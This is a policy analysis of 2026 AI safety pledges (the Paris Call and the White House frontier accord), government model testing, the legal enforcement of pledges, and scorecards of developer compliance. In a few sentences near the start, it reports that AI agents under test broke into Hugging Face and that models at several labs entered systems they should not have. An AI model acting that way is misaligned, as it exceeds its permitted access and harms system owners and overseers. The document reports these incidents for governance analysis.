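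Under the Paris Call, developers promise to have ways to shut down models they control, even during training and internal use. This is a useful addition because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested. The promise on outside evaluation is much weaker. Developers will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only in line with existing practices, so a company that has never allowed outside evaluation could argue that it is keeping its word. The signatories also agree to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on serious incidents would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth.

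The list of signatories differs between published versions of the declaration. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies on 9 November. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Only the Dutch version includes verification among the urgent priorities.

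Companies can also choose the pledge that suits them. Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but not the Paris Call, while Microsoft did the reverse. No Chinese developer signed either pledge, although Zhipu AI joined the Seoul commitments.

### The 2026 accord in detail

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that President Trump published the two-page accord on his social network, Truth Social. Its formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (Webindia123, 2026), which quotes much of the text. Five of the companies' chief executives and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the accord.

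The accord contained four commitments but no dates. The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates.

| Commitment | Deadline | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls to monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to keep models out of systems they should not enter | Announce a plan and timetable by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January | Whether all six companies will share one minimum or each will write its own |
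| An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure staff fix any faults | Form it by 31 December | Whether the team can delay a release |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December | When the first audit must finish, what the auditor may see and whether anyone will publish the findings |
| An independent board committee that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems | Aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance | What the committee must do if executives disagree with an auditor |

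The wording about keeping models out of other systems reflects the incidents during testing at Anthropic and OpenAI. Mascellino notes that Meta had also disclosed such an incident.

The timetable is flawed because the board committee is due to meet before it can have much evidence. An auditor hired on 31 December would have 31 days before the committee's deadline, but METR's study of Anthropic's pace took eleven weeks. The minimum standards are due on the same day as the meeting, so a committee that meets early might have no standards to apply. At the first meeting, directors will probably hear mainly from the executives whose work they are supposed to review.

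A committee could still use that meeting to set a date for the first audit report, approve the list of records the auditor will see, and schedule a second meeting to discuss the findings without executives in the room.

The committee's deadline is also the least binding, because a company that tried and failed to meet it would not have broken its promise. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to have" the committee meet by 31 January.

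The accord makes the board committee, and nobody outside the company, responsible for acting on an auditor's findings. None of the four commitments requires a company to send an audit to the government, publish a summary or hold back a model after a bad result. If a committee accepts a poor excuse, customers may never hear about it. This is a particular concern at SpaceX, where Elon Musk has enough votes to replace directors who displease him. An auditor can partly protect itself by refusing the job unless its contract lets it report directly to the committee and publish its main conclusions.

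The administration has at least set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to follow up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the companies face no penalty for missing the December and January dates, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

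### Government tests before release

Developers can also give federal agencies access to their most capable models for testing 30 days before release, under a separate scheme that Trump created by executive order on 2 June 2026. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, but the administration shortened the period after industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

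Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that agencies develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough for the scheme to cover. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the government cannot approve or block a launch under the scheme.

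An auditor under the accord checks whether a company's controls work, while government testers under the scheme measure how dangerous a model could be in a cyberattack, using secret knowledge that a private auditor lacks. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already signed agreements with developers in May to test models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

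Officials finished the rules for the June scheme by their deadline but would not reveal what they contained, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). In August they discussed the rules with the leading companies at the White House. Smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). It makes sense to keep the tests secret because they could help an attacker, but that reason doesn't apply to basic rules such as how officials will protect a developer's secrets or what happens after a worrying result.

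The scheme may also not be fully voluntary. In June, the administration applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, recounts this episode and argues that the scheme amounts to licensing. Developers may well hesitate to refuse a test after what happened in June. This gives the government leverage without the published criteria and right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

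### How a promise gains legal force

Courts are unlikely to enforce the accord itself, because no statute requires companies to keep it and it gives nobody a clear right to sue. But a company that repeats a promise from the accord in a safety framework, advertisement, prospectus or contract can face legal consequences for breaking it.

| Legal route | Who can enforce it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
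| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The state's attorney general | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| The EU's AI Act, with its code of practice | The European Commission | Up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model |
| Consumer protection law | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and, in some states, customers | Orders to stop, refunds and fines, depending on the law |
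| Securities law | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and investors | Fines, and damages for investors' losses |
| Contract | The other party | Damages, or the end of the contract |

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework and follow it. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, writes in its framework that an outsider will review every major release. If Alder skips a review, it breaks state law, even though no law required it to promise one. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk can also break the law. Alder must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone is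 in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

But Alder decides most of what its framework contains. It can weaken a promise as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may encourage cautious lawyers to replace "will" with "may", because a vague promise is harder to break.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. After amendments, it largely follows California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither law lets an injured member of the public sue a developer for breaking its framework.

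**The EU code.** The AI Act requires developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the European Union to assess and reduce serious risks, wherever they are based. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice explaining how. Signatories must write a safety framework, report serious incidents and, in most cases, have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

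Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. Meta still has to convince the Commission by other means that it meets the same legal duties. Companies therefore have a practical reason to sign the code, which they do not have for the accord or the Paris Call. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The size of a penalty matters as much as its existence. If Alder has annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum fine for one violation equals about 26 minutes of sales, while the EU's maximum would be $600 million, or 11 days. Suppose skipping a promised test would let Alder launch a week early and earn an extra $50 million. California's fine alone would not deter it, but the EU's might if Alder thought the chance of the Commission imposing the full amount was greater than one in twelve.

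**Consumer protection.** The FTC can act against a company that misleads customers about something that matters to them. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order and seek fines if the company violates that order. In 2012 Facebook accepted such an order after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, many of which it had made voluntarily. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order.

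A safety pledge could lead to the same result, but only if it is precise. An investigator can establish whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but would struggle to disprove that it "aimed" to hold a meeting. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, so he might have to investigate companies whose cooperation the task force needs. State attorneys general don't have this conflict and can bring their own cases.

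**Securities disclosure.** Investors can sue a company that misleads them about something important, and the SEC can act against it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX after the first of its two fatal crashes, without admitting or denying the findings. Anthropic faces a stricter rule for the documents it used to sell shares to the public in November. Buyers who lose money because of an important false statement in those documents do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

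A listed developer can be liable to its shareholders for misleading safety claims, so its lawyers have good reason to check them. But this liability covers shareholders' losses from a fall in the share price, not the harm a model did to outsiders. Vague or hopeful statements, such as a commitment to "responsible" AI, seldom lead to liability.

A large customer can copy a developer's pledge into its contract. A bank could require the developer to keep an outside auditor for the length of the contract, give the bank a summary of each audit, and let the bank end the contract without a fee if the audits stop. The bank would then have a remedy that the accord does not offer. Smaller customers could use the same clause, and a developer that already intends to keep its pledge has little reason to refuse.

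The US government could be the most powerful customer. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, and a whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf. If agencies made the accord's four commitments a condition of buying AI, a supplier that knowingly made a false statement about an audit could owe those damages.

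A developer's leaders should know every promise the company has made and where it made them. A simple register would list each pledge, its owner, its deadline and the evidence that the company kept it. The board should see the register before anyone signs another pledge, and should also see any proposal to make an existing promise vaguer.

### Bills before Congress

Congress has not turned any of the four pledges into law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

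| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers would be liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions, and the government could limit how fast capabilities grow |

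The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. The White House (2026) has proposed its own national AI policy framework, which Congress has not enacted either.

OpenAI's proposal, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, argues that many of the necessary parts already exist, including earlier voluntary commitments and the company's work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what it would take to make OpenAI's plan work. It concludes that the duties the plan lists must be carried out in order, and that the most important ones, such as outside audits and comparable safety reports, depend on earlier steps that the plan does not spell out. For example, a law that requires audits in six months will achieve little if nobody has agreed what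 an auditor should check.

### Do pledges lead to law or delay it?

The best argument for voluntary terms is that companies can adopt them quickly. Six rival companies signed the accord 17 days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI progress, and two months later they had dates for carrying it out. By contrast, the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a developer of general-purpose models until August 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, about a year and a half before it takes effect.

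Pledges are also easier to correct. If the first audits under the accord show that auditors need access to logs it doesn't mention, the companies can add that access at their next meeting.

A pledge can also serve as a trial for a law. The Seoul commitments spread safety frameworks to more companies in 2024, and by the end of 2025 the EU code and laws in California and New York all relied on such frameworks. Legislators could study existing frameworks before deciding what to require, and companies had already trained people to write them. The accord's signatories accept that this could happen again: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

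Critics fear that a pledge gives politicians an excuse not to legislate. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord helps officials defend that preference, because they can point to audits and board committees when someone demands a law. More than three years after the 2023 commitments, no federal statute covers the same issues. The commitments may not have caused the delay, since Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law.

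A pledge may also weaken the eventual law. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord a start that "the whole industry could come to", according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). Terms that suit every company are seldom demanding, and if Congress copied the accord's, it would require audits without setting a standard for passing them. California's law has a similar weakness because it requires developers to follow frameworks they write themselves.

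The history of safety frameworks suggests that pledges can lead to a law, but mainly where legislators already want one, as they did in California, New York and the European Union. The current US administration does not seem to want one, so the accord is more likely to replace a federal law than to lead to one.

The signatories could reduce that risk by adding an end date. For instance, they could agree to support a law requiring the four commitments once their auditors finish a first round of work, or sooner if any of the six misses a deadline. A company that keeps its promises would lose little under such a law, and competitors that never signed the accord would have to meet the same requirements.

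## Whether companies did what they pledged

It is too early to check whether companies have kept the two pledges they signed in autumn 2026. Researchers have had more time to assess compliance with the White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024. Two regular scorecards also grade developers on safety and openness, regardless of what the companies have signed.

### The White House commitments of 2023

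Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or indicators, and answered each one for all 16 companies. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions and agreed on 76 per cent, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the questions left a lot of room for judgement.

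The seventh commitment, on risks to society, shows how the method works. In a single sentence, the companies promised to empower their trust and safety teams (the staff who deal with abuse of a product), advance AI safety research, advance privacy and protect children. Each promise became an indicator. The table gives OpenAI's results.

| Indicator | Evidence the researchers found | Score |
|---|---|---|
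| Empowers trust and safety teams | A Safety and Security Committee, but no mention of a trust and safety team | 0 |
| Advances AI safety research | The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's safety framework | 1 |
| Advances privacy | A document on limiting personal information in training and in models' answers | 1 |
| Protects children | Partnerships with two organisations that fight child sexual abuse material | 1 |

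OpenAI therefore scored 75 per cent on this commitment. Across all eight commitments, it met 25 of the 30 indicators, or 83 per cent, the highest total of any company.

Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step because the White House had never said how much would be enough. A document about consumer privacy was enough to count as advancing privacy. Meta earned the point for protecting children through similar partnerships, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child exploitation there. OpenAI's score of 83 per cent therefore means that it could show some relevant action on 25 points, not that it kept 83 per cent of its promises well.

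| Overall score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 37% to 53% | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The average was 53 per cent, though the abstract of Wang and colleagues' conference paper gives 54 per cent and the journal's web page gives 52. Some of Apple's zeros are excusable because it signed in July 2024 and had five months to publish something, while every other company had at least 15.

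The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight averaged 45. Signing early may not explain the gap, because the first seven were almost the same group of large developers as the members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that shares warnings. Inflection, the only one of the seven that was not a member, scored 37 per cent.

Companies did best where a commitment cost them little.

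| Commitment | Average score | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% | Companies whose models make neither passed automatically |
| Report what models can and cannot do | 64% | All 16 described their models' abilities, which also helps to sell them |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Twelve got credit for safety research, but only Google and Inflection for empowering a trust and safety team |
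| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a government-run consortium, but only Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to models for testing |
| Attack their own models to find dangers | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger the pledge named |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company got credit for helping the public understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
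| Protect model weights from theft | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The last result is the most worrying, because someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues looked for security measures designed for the weights, a programme to detect disloyal insiders, and limits on which staff can access the weights. They found two of the three at each of Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and no more than one at any other developer.

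The study also gives a higher average for this commitment, 23 per cent. The two averages differ in how they score Palantir, a software company that the researchers did not regard as a frontier developer. Palantir gets zero in the lower average and full marks by default in the higher one. Leaving it out gives about 18 per cent.

### What a zero means, and what a one means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to earn the point. The company may have done nothing, acted without telling anyone, or published something that did not quite match the question. Anthropic, for example, lost a point on access to model weights because its policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they covered the weights. IBM and Nvidia sell security services to customers but did not clearly disclose that they used the same protections when training their own models,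 though Nvidia probably does restrict which employees can copy its most valuable files.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. On the other seven, a score of zero means that outsiders can't tell whether the company kept its word, which is a poor result for a pledge meant to earn the public's trust. Companies have good reason to keep some security details from thieves. But at least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on model weights, so the others could probably have disclosed more without revealing much that thieves could use.

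A score of one on an indicator can also mislead. Palantir satisfied 14 of the 30 indicators, or 47 per cent, but it passed seven of them automatically (four on labelling and three on model weights). Without those seven, it satisfied 7 of 23, or 30 per cent.

A score of one also doesn't show that a company did the work well. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quoted Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, who found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders for reporting flaws but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Stein-Perlman also said OpenAI's scheme left out problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks for the scheme because they found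 that it did cover such problems. OpenAI may have changed the scheme between the two checks, or the checkers may have read its rules differently.

Testing raises the same problem. Transformer recounts a Washington Post report that OpenAI rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week. According to a whistleblower, staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI still scored 100 per cent for testing in the later study, which used the documents for a newer model, o1. Those documents list the dangers that testers covered, but they don't show whether executives would have delayed the launch if the results had been bad.

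Wang and colleagues want future pledges to state what evidence would count as success, to fit each company's role, and to let the public check the result. They suggest that every signatory report, six months after signing, what it did about each commitment. They praise a page on which Anthropic lists its promises beside its actions, but they would not take a company's own list as proof. Meta, for example, claimed to have kept its promise to share information by publishing details of its models. The researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond public disclosure.

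### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they specified a document and a deadline. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had until a summit in France in early 2025 to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a risk intolerable. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives the deadline as 10 February.

The table follows the early 2025 list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* and separates the first 16 signatories from the four that joined later.

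| What the company had published | First 16 signatories | Later four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A safety framework | 10: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | 2: Magic, Nvidia | 12 |
| Something narrower | 2: IBM, Samsung | 0 | 2 |
| No framework | 4: Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 2: 01.AI, MiniMax | 6 |

IBM summarised how it already governed AI but did not publish a framework for severe risks. Samsung published one for AI that runs on devices such as phones.

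METR counted 12 frameworks in March 2025, a month after the deadline. One of them, xAI's, was still a draft, and the company did not publish a full version until August. So at most 11 of the 20 signatories, and at most nine of the first 16, met the deadline with a finished document.

Progress then stopped. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still counted twelve companies with such policies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute found no framework at Mistral or at Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, more than two years after both signed. The lack of a framework matters at Mistral, Europe's leading developer, though it may not matter much at a signatory that no longer trains frontier models.

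Counting documents also treats a thin framework the same as a thorough one. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies' promises, checked the first 16 signatories against every part of the pledge. It found that most, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had fallen short on at least one part. Meta fell short even though it had published a framework.

Companies' record on the pledge's strongest promise, to hold back any model that is too risky, has got worse since 2025. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. They also found nothing in xAI's framework that connected crossing a threshold to a decision about release. All five companies count as having published a framework. But a company that will stop only if its rivals do is arguably no longer keeping the promise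 it made in Seoul, even if its framework is longer and better written than in 2025.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, grades developers about twice a year. Its Summer 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. It draws on public sources and a company survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, from A to F, against a fixed standard. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades.

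The table shows the overall result and three of the six areas. "Existential safety" covers a company's plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B− | B+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B− | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | B− | D | Yes |
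| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C− | D+ | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | D− (0.88) | D− | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− (0.87) | D− | D | F | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D− | F | No |

Small differences in letter grades mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, but it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points, and one passage of the full report still gives it a C+.

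The large gaps are more informative. The four companies that ignored the survey also have the four lowest scores. A company with little to show may prefer not to answer, but not answering also lowers its score directly, because reviewers have less evidence to give it credit for.

None of the companies assessed had run a controlled trial of how much its current flagship model would help people cause harm, and almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its own safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had already been using its model widely for some time when outsiders finished testing it, so those tests came too late to protect against problems during that earlier use.

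OpenAI also told the institute in the survey that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. The study of the 2023 pledge could not reveal this gap. In that study, Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for sharing information, partly because it let government testers examine its models. Both findings can be true, since giving testers access to a model does not oblige a company to report an accident. Since January 2026, California's law has required OpenAI to report the most serious incidents, whatever its own policy says.

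### Is the panel too harsh?

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its fears. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. A panel with different views might well have given higher grades.

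The choice of indicators supports this objection. One is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute itself, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A careful developer can reasonably disagree with the statement and decline the survey. The institute also keeps individual reviewers' grades secret, so nobody outside can see whether one or two harsh reviewers lowered the averages.

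One way to test the objection is to drop existential safety, the area where a reviewer's general outlook probably matters most. The overall score is the average of the six areas, so the effect can be estimated. Anthropic would rise to between 2.8 and 3.0, a B−. Mistral could reach at most 0.40 and DeepSeek 0.56, so both would still fall short of the 0.7 needed for a D−. xAI might barely pass. The panel's outlook may therefore have lowered the leaders' scores by part of a grade, but it doesn't explain why Mistral came last.

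Mistral had a different complaint, telling Axios that the index penalises open models. Mistral publishes its models' weights, so customers can adapt them and add the safety controls they need. It also argued that it is risky for a handful of companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone, and that models open to independent scrutiny are a check on that risk.

This is partly fair. The index gives companies credit for stopping customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, which is nearly impossible once anyone can download the weights. Open weights also let outside researchers study a model without the developer's permission, and the top-ranked companies offer much less of this access.

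A company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework, as Mistral promised in Seoul, or a policy to protect whistleblowers. The decision to release a model is also more serious when its weights are open, because the developer can't recall it once thousands of people have copied it. Customers can protect themselves with their own controls, but a criminal who downloads the same model will not install them.

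### Disclosure over time

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best of these checks for judging whether developers are becoming more open, though even it doesn't show this well. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have run it since 2023. A *foundation model* is a large general-purpose model that people can adapt to many uses. The index's 100 questions cover what the model's developer discloses, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the developer used and how people use the finished model.

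| Edition | Developers | Average out of 100 | How the researchers got their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | They searched public documents |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Developers submitted reports on the same 100 questions |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven developers submitted reports, and the researchers prepared the other six |

The early figures come from *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) and the latest from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). At first sight, developers quickly became more transparent, then less so again.

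Some of the fall comes from changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new questions and made several old ones harder. It also scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 points each. The earlier rise is not entirely reliable either, because a developer that fills in its own report can include facts it had never published before. A fair measure of the trend would require asking the same companies the same questions each time. Without that, the evidence that disclosure was low in 2025 is much stronger than the evidence for how far it fell.

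IBM's score of 95 in the latest edition also shows that a large company can be open if it wants to. Anthropic ranked first for sharing information in the AI Safety Index. But according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), it did not submit a transparency report, so the researchers had to prepare one for it.

Public scores may also fall because companies are sharing more with governments and one another in private. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which looked at how 13 organisations document the effects of their models, warns that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. A private warning to a rival can protect people without raising either company's score, but customers and researchers can't check it and have to trust that the rival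 will act.

### Where the four measures agree

| Measure | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Study of the 2023 commitments | Whether a company has published evidence of some action on each part of the pledge | Private action, and whether the work was any good |
| Count of Seoul frameworks | Whether the promised document exists | What it requires, and whether the company follows it |
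| AI Safety Index | How experts judge a company's practices as a whole | Anything hidden from the public and left out of the survey |
| Transparency Index | How much a developer discloses about its models | Whether what it discloses is safe |

The study of the 2023 commitments and the AI Safety Index have four companies in common, and both put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google well ahead of Meta. OpenAI narrowly leads on the 2023 commitments, while Anthropic leads the index, partly because of its governance, which the 2023 pledge did not cover. Anthropic also ranks first in SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks. Mistral, which has no safety framework, fails the index.

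This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measures overlap. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the study of the 2023 commitments and the Transparency Index. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, although its own reviewers set the grades. All four measures also rely mainly on what companies choose to publish, so companies that publish more have an advantage.

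A company can be open about its models and still fall short on its safety commitments. IBM has by far the best record on the Transparency Index, but it scored only 53 per cent on the 2023 commitments and never published the framework it had promised in Seoul. The index result is useful to customers who want to know what went into a model, but they need the other two to judge what the company would do about a dangerous one.

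A customer would learn little from any of the four about how well companies protect model weights. Wang and colleagues gave a zero to companies that disclosed nothing, while the Future of Life Institute chose not to grade the subject because companies disclose so little about it. An outside auditor could inspect the locks, access records and staff checks, then publish only whether they met an agreed standard, which would tell customers what they need to know without helping a thief.

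## Whether pledges change what developers do

A company can keep a promise without doing anything differently. OpenAI hired more than 50 outside experts to look for dangers in GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Four months later it pledged to the White House that it would have outsiders test its models, and it later received full marks for testing in the study of the 2023 commitments. A pledge can also change a company's behaviour even if the company doesn't fully keep it. xAI had only a draft framework by the Seoul deadline, but it might never have written one without a deadline.

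### Why a good score cannot show cause

To find out whether a pledge mattered, researchers need to know what the company would have done without it. Nobody can observe that, and a score given after the company signed is a poor guide to it. The first seven companies to sign the 2023 commitments scored well above those that joined later. Signing early may have made them more careful, but most of them already had large safety teams, so signing required little of them. Companies also negotiate the wording of a pledge, and their lawyers have good reason to accept only what the company already does or plans to do.

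A better method compares companies that signed a pledge with companies that did not, before and after the signing. For example, researchers could measure how often developers in each group tested a new model before letting staff use it.

| | Before the pledge | After the pledge | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that signed | 40% | 70% | +30 points |
| Companies that did not | 30% | 50% | +20 points |

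The signatories improved by 30 points (70 − 40), but the other companies improved by 20 without signing anything, perhaps because models were becoming more dangerous, so the pledge probably added only 10 (30 − 20). Economists call this method *difference in differences*. It avoids crediting the pledge with the signatories' whole improvement, or with the 20-point gap between the two groups' later scores (70 − 50). It assumes that both groups would have improved equally without the pledge, which would be wrong if the signatories had already been hiring more testers.

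The larger obstacle is that there are so few frontier developers. Of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index, all but Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Seoul commitments. There are 36 ways to pick two companies out of nine, so if those two improved the least, the probability of that happening by chance would be one in 36, low enough for most researchers to take the result seriously. If a single signatory improved less than one of them, the probability would rise to one in 18, which would be too high for most researchers to do so.

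Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. Alibaba and DeepSeek are Chinese, so they face different laws and customers, and both signed a similar Chinese industry pledge in December 2024. Companies that don't sign may also copy those that do, so a pledge that influenced the whole industry could seem to have had no effect.

A government could allow a fairer test by randomly assigning signatories to start in January or July. The White House accord gave all six companies the same deadlines, so it can't provide this comparison. For now, most of the evidence comes from cases in which developers changed their behaviour after making a promise, and each change has at least one other plausible explanation.

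### Three signs of an effect

Anthropic's biology safeguards are probably the best example of a pledge changing what a developer did. Under its earlier policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons had to have a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic says it developed more accurate classifiers to meet this standard. It switched the protections on in May 2025 for its new model, Claude Opus 4, before it was sure the model needed them. A company without a written rule could more easily have waited for certainty.

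Anthropic had other reasons to act, however, including that a biological attack traced to its model could have destroyed the company. OpenAI applied similar safeguards two months later, which Anthropic counts as evidence of its influence, but both companies were watching their models improve at biology. Anthropic also made its own standard easier to meet about a week before switching the protections on, by no longer requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. The claim that the policy drove the work comes from Anthropic. An auditor could check it by comparing when staff asked for money and people for the classifiers with when the policy required them.

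The safeguards probably came earlier because of the policy. Without it, executives would have had to decide how much protection was enough when a model was already finished and ready for release.

The spread of safety frameworks is better documented. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own, although Google DeepMind took about eight months. Those three were the only frontier developers with frameworks when the Seoul summit opened in May 2024, and nine more companies had published one by March 2025. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, and at least six of the nine published in February 2025, the month of the commitments' deadline. If companies had only been responding to more dangerous models, their publication dates should have been more spread out.

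Another explanation is that the companies expected regulation. By February 2025 the European Union had passed its AI Act and was drafting a code of practice that called for safety frameworks, so many of the companies would soon have needed one anyway. The deadline also produced documents rather than safeguards, so it is good evidence that a pledge with a date can make companies publish something, but much weaker evidence that they then treated their models differently.

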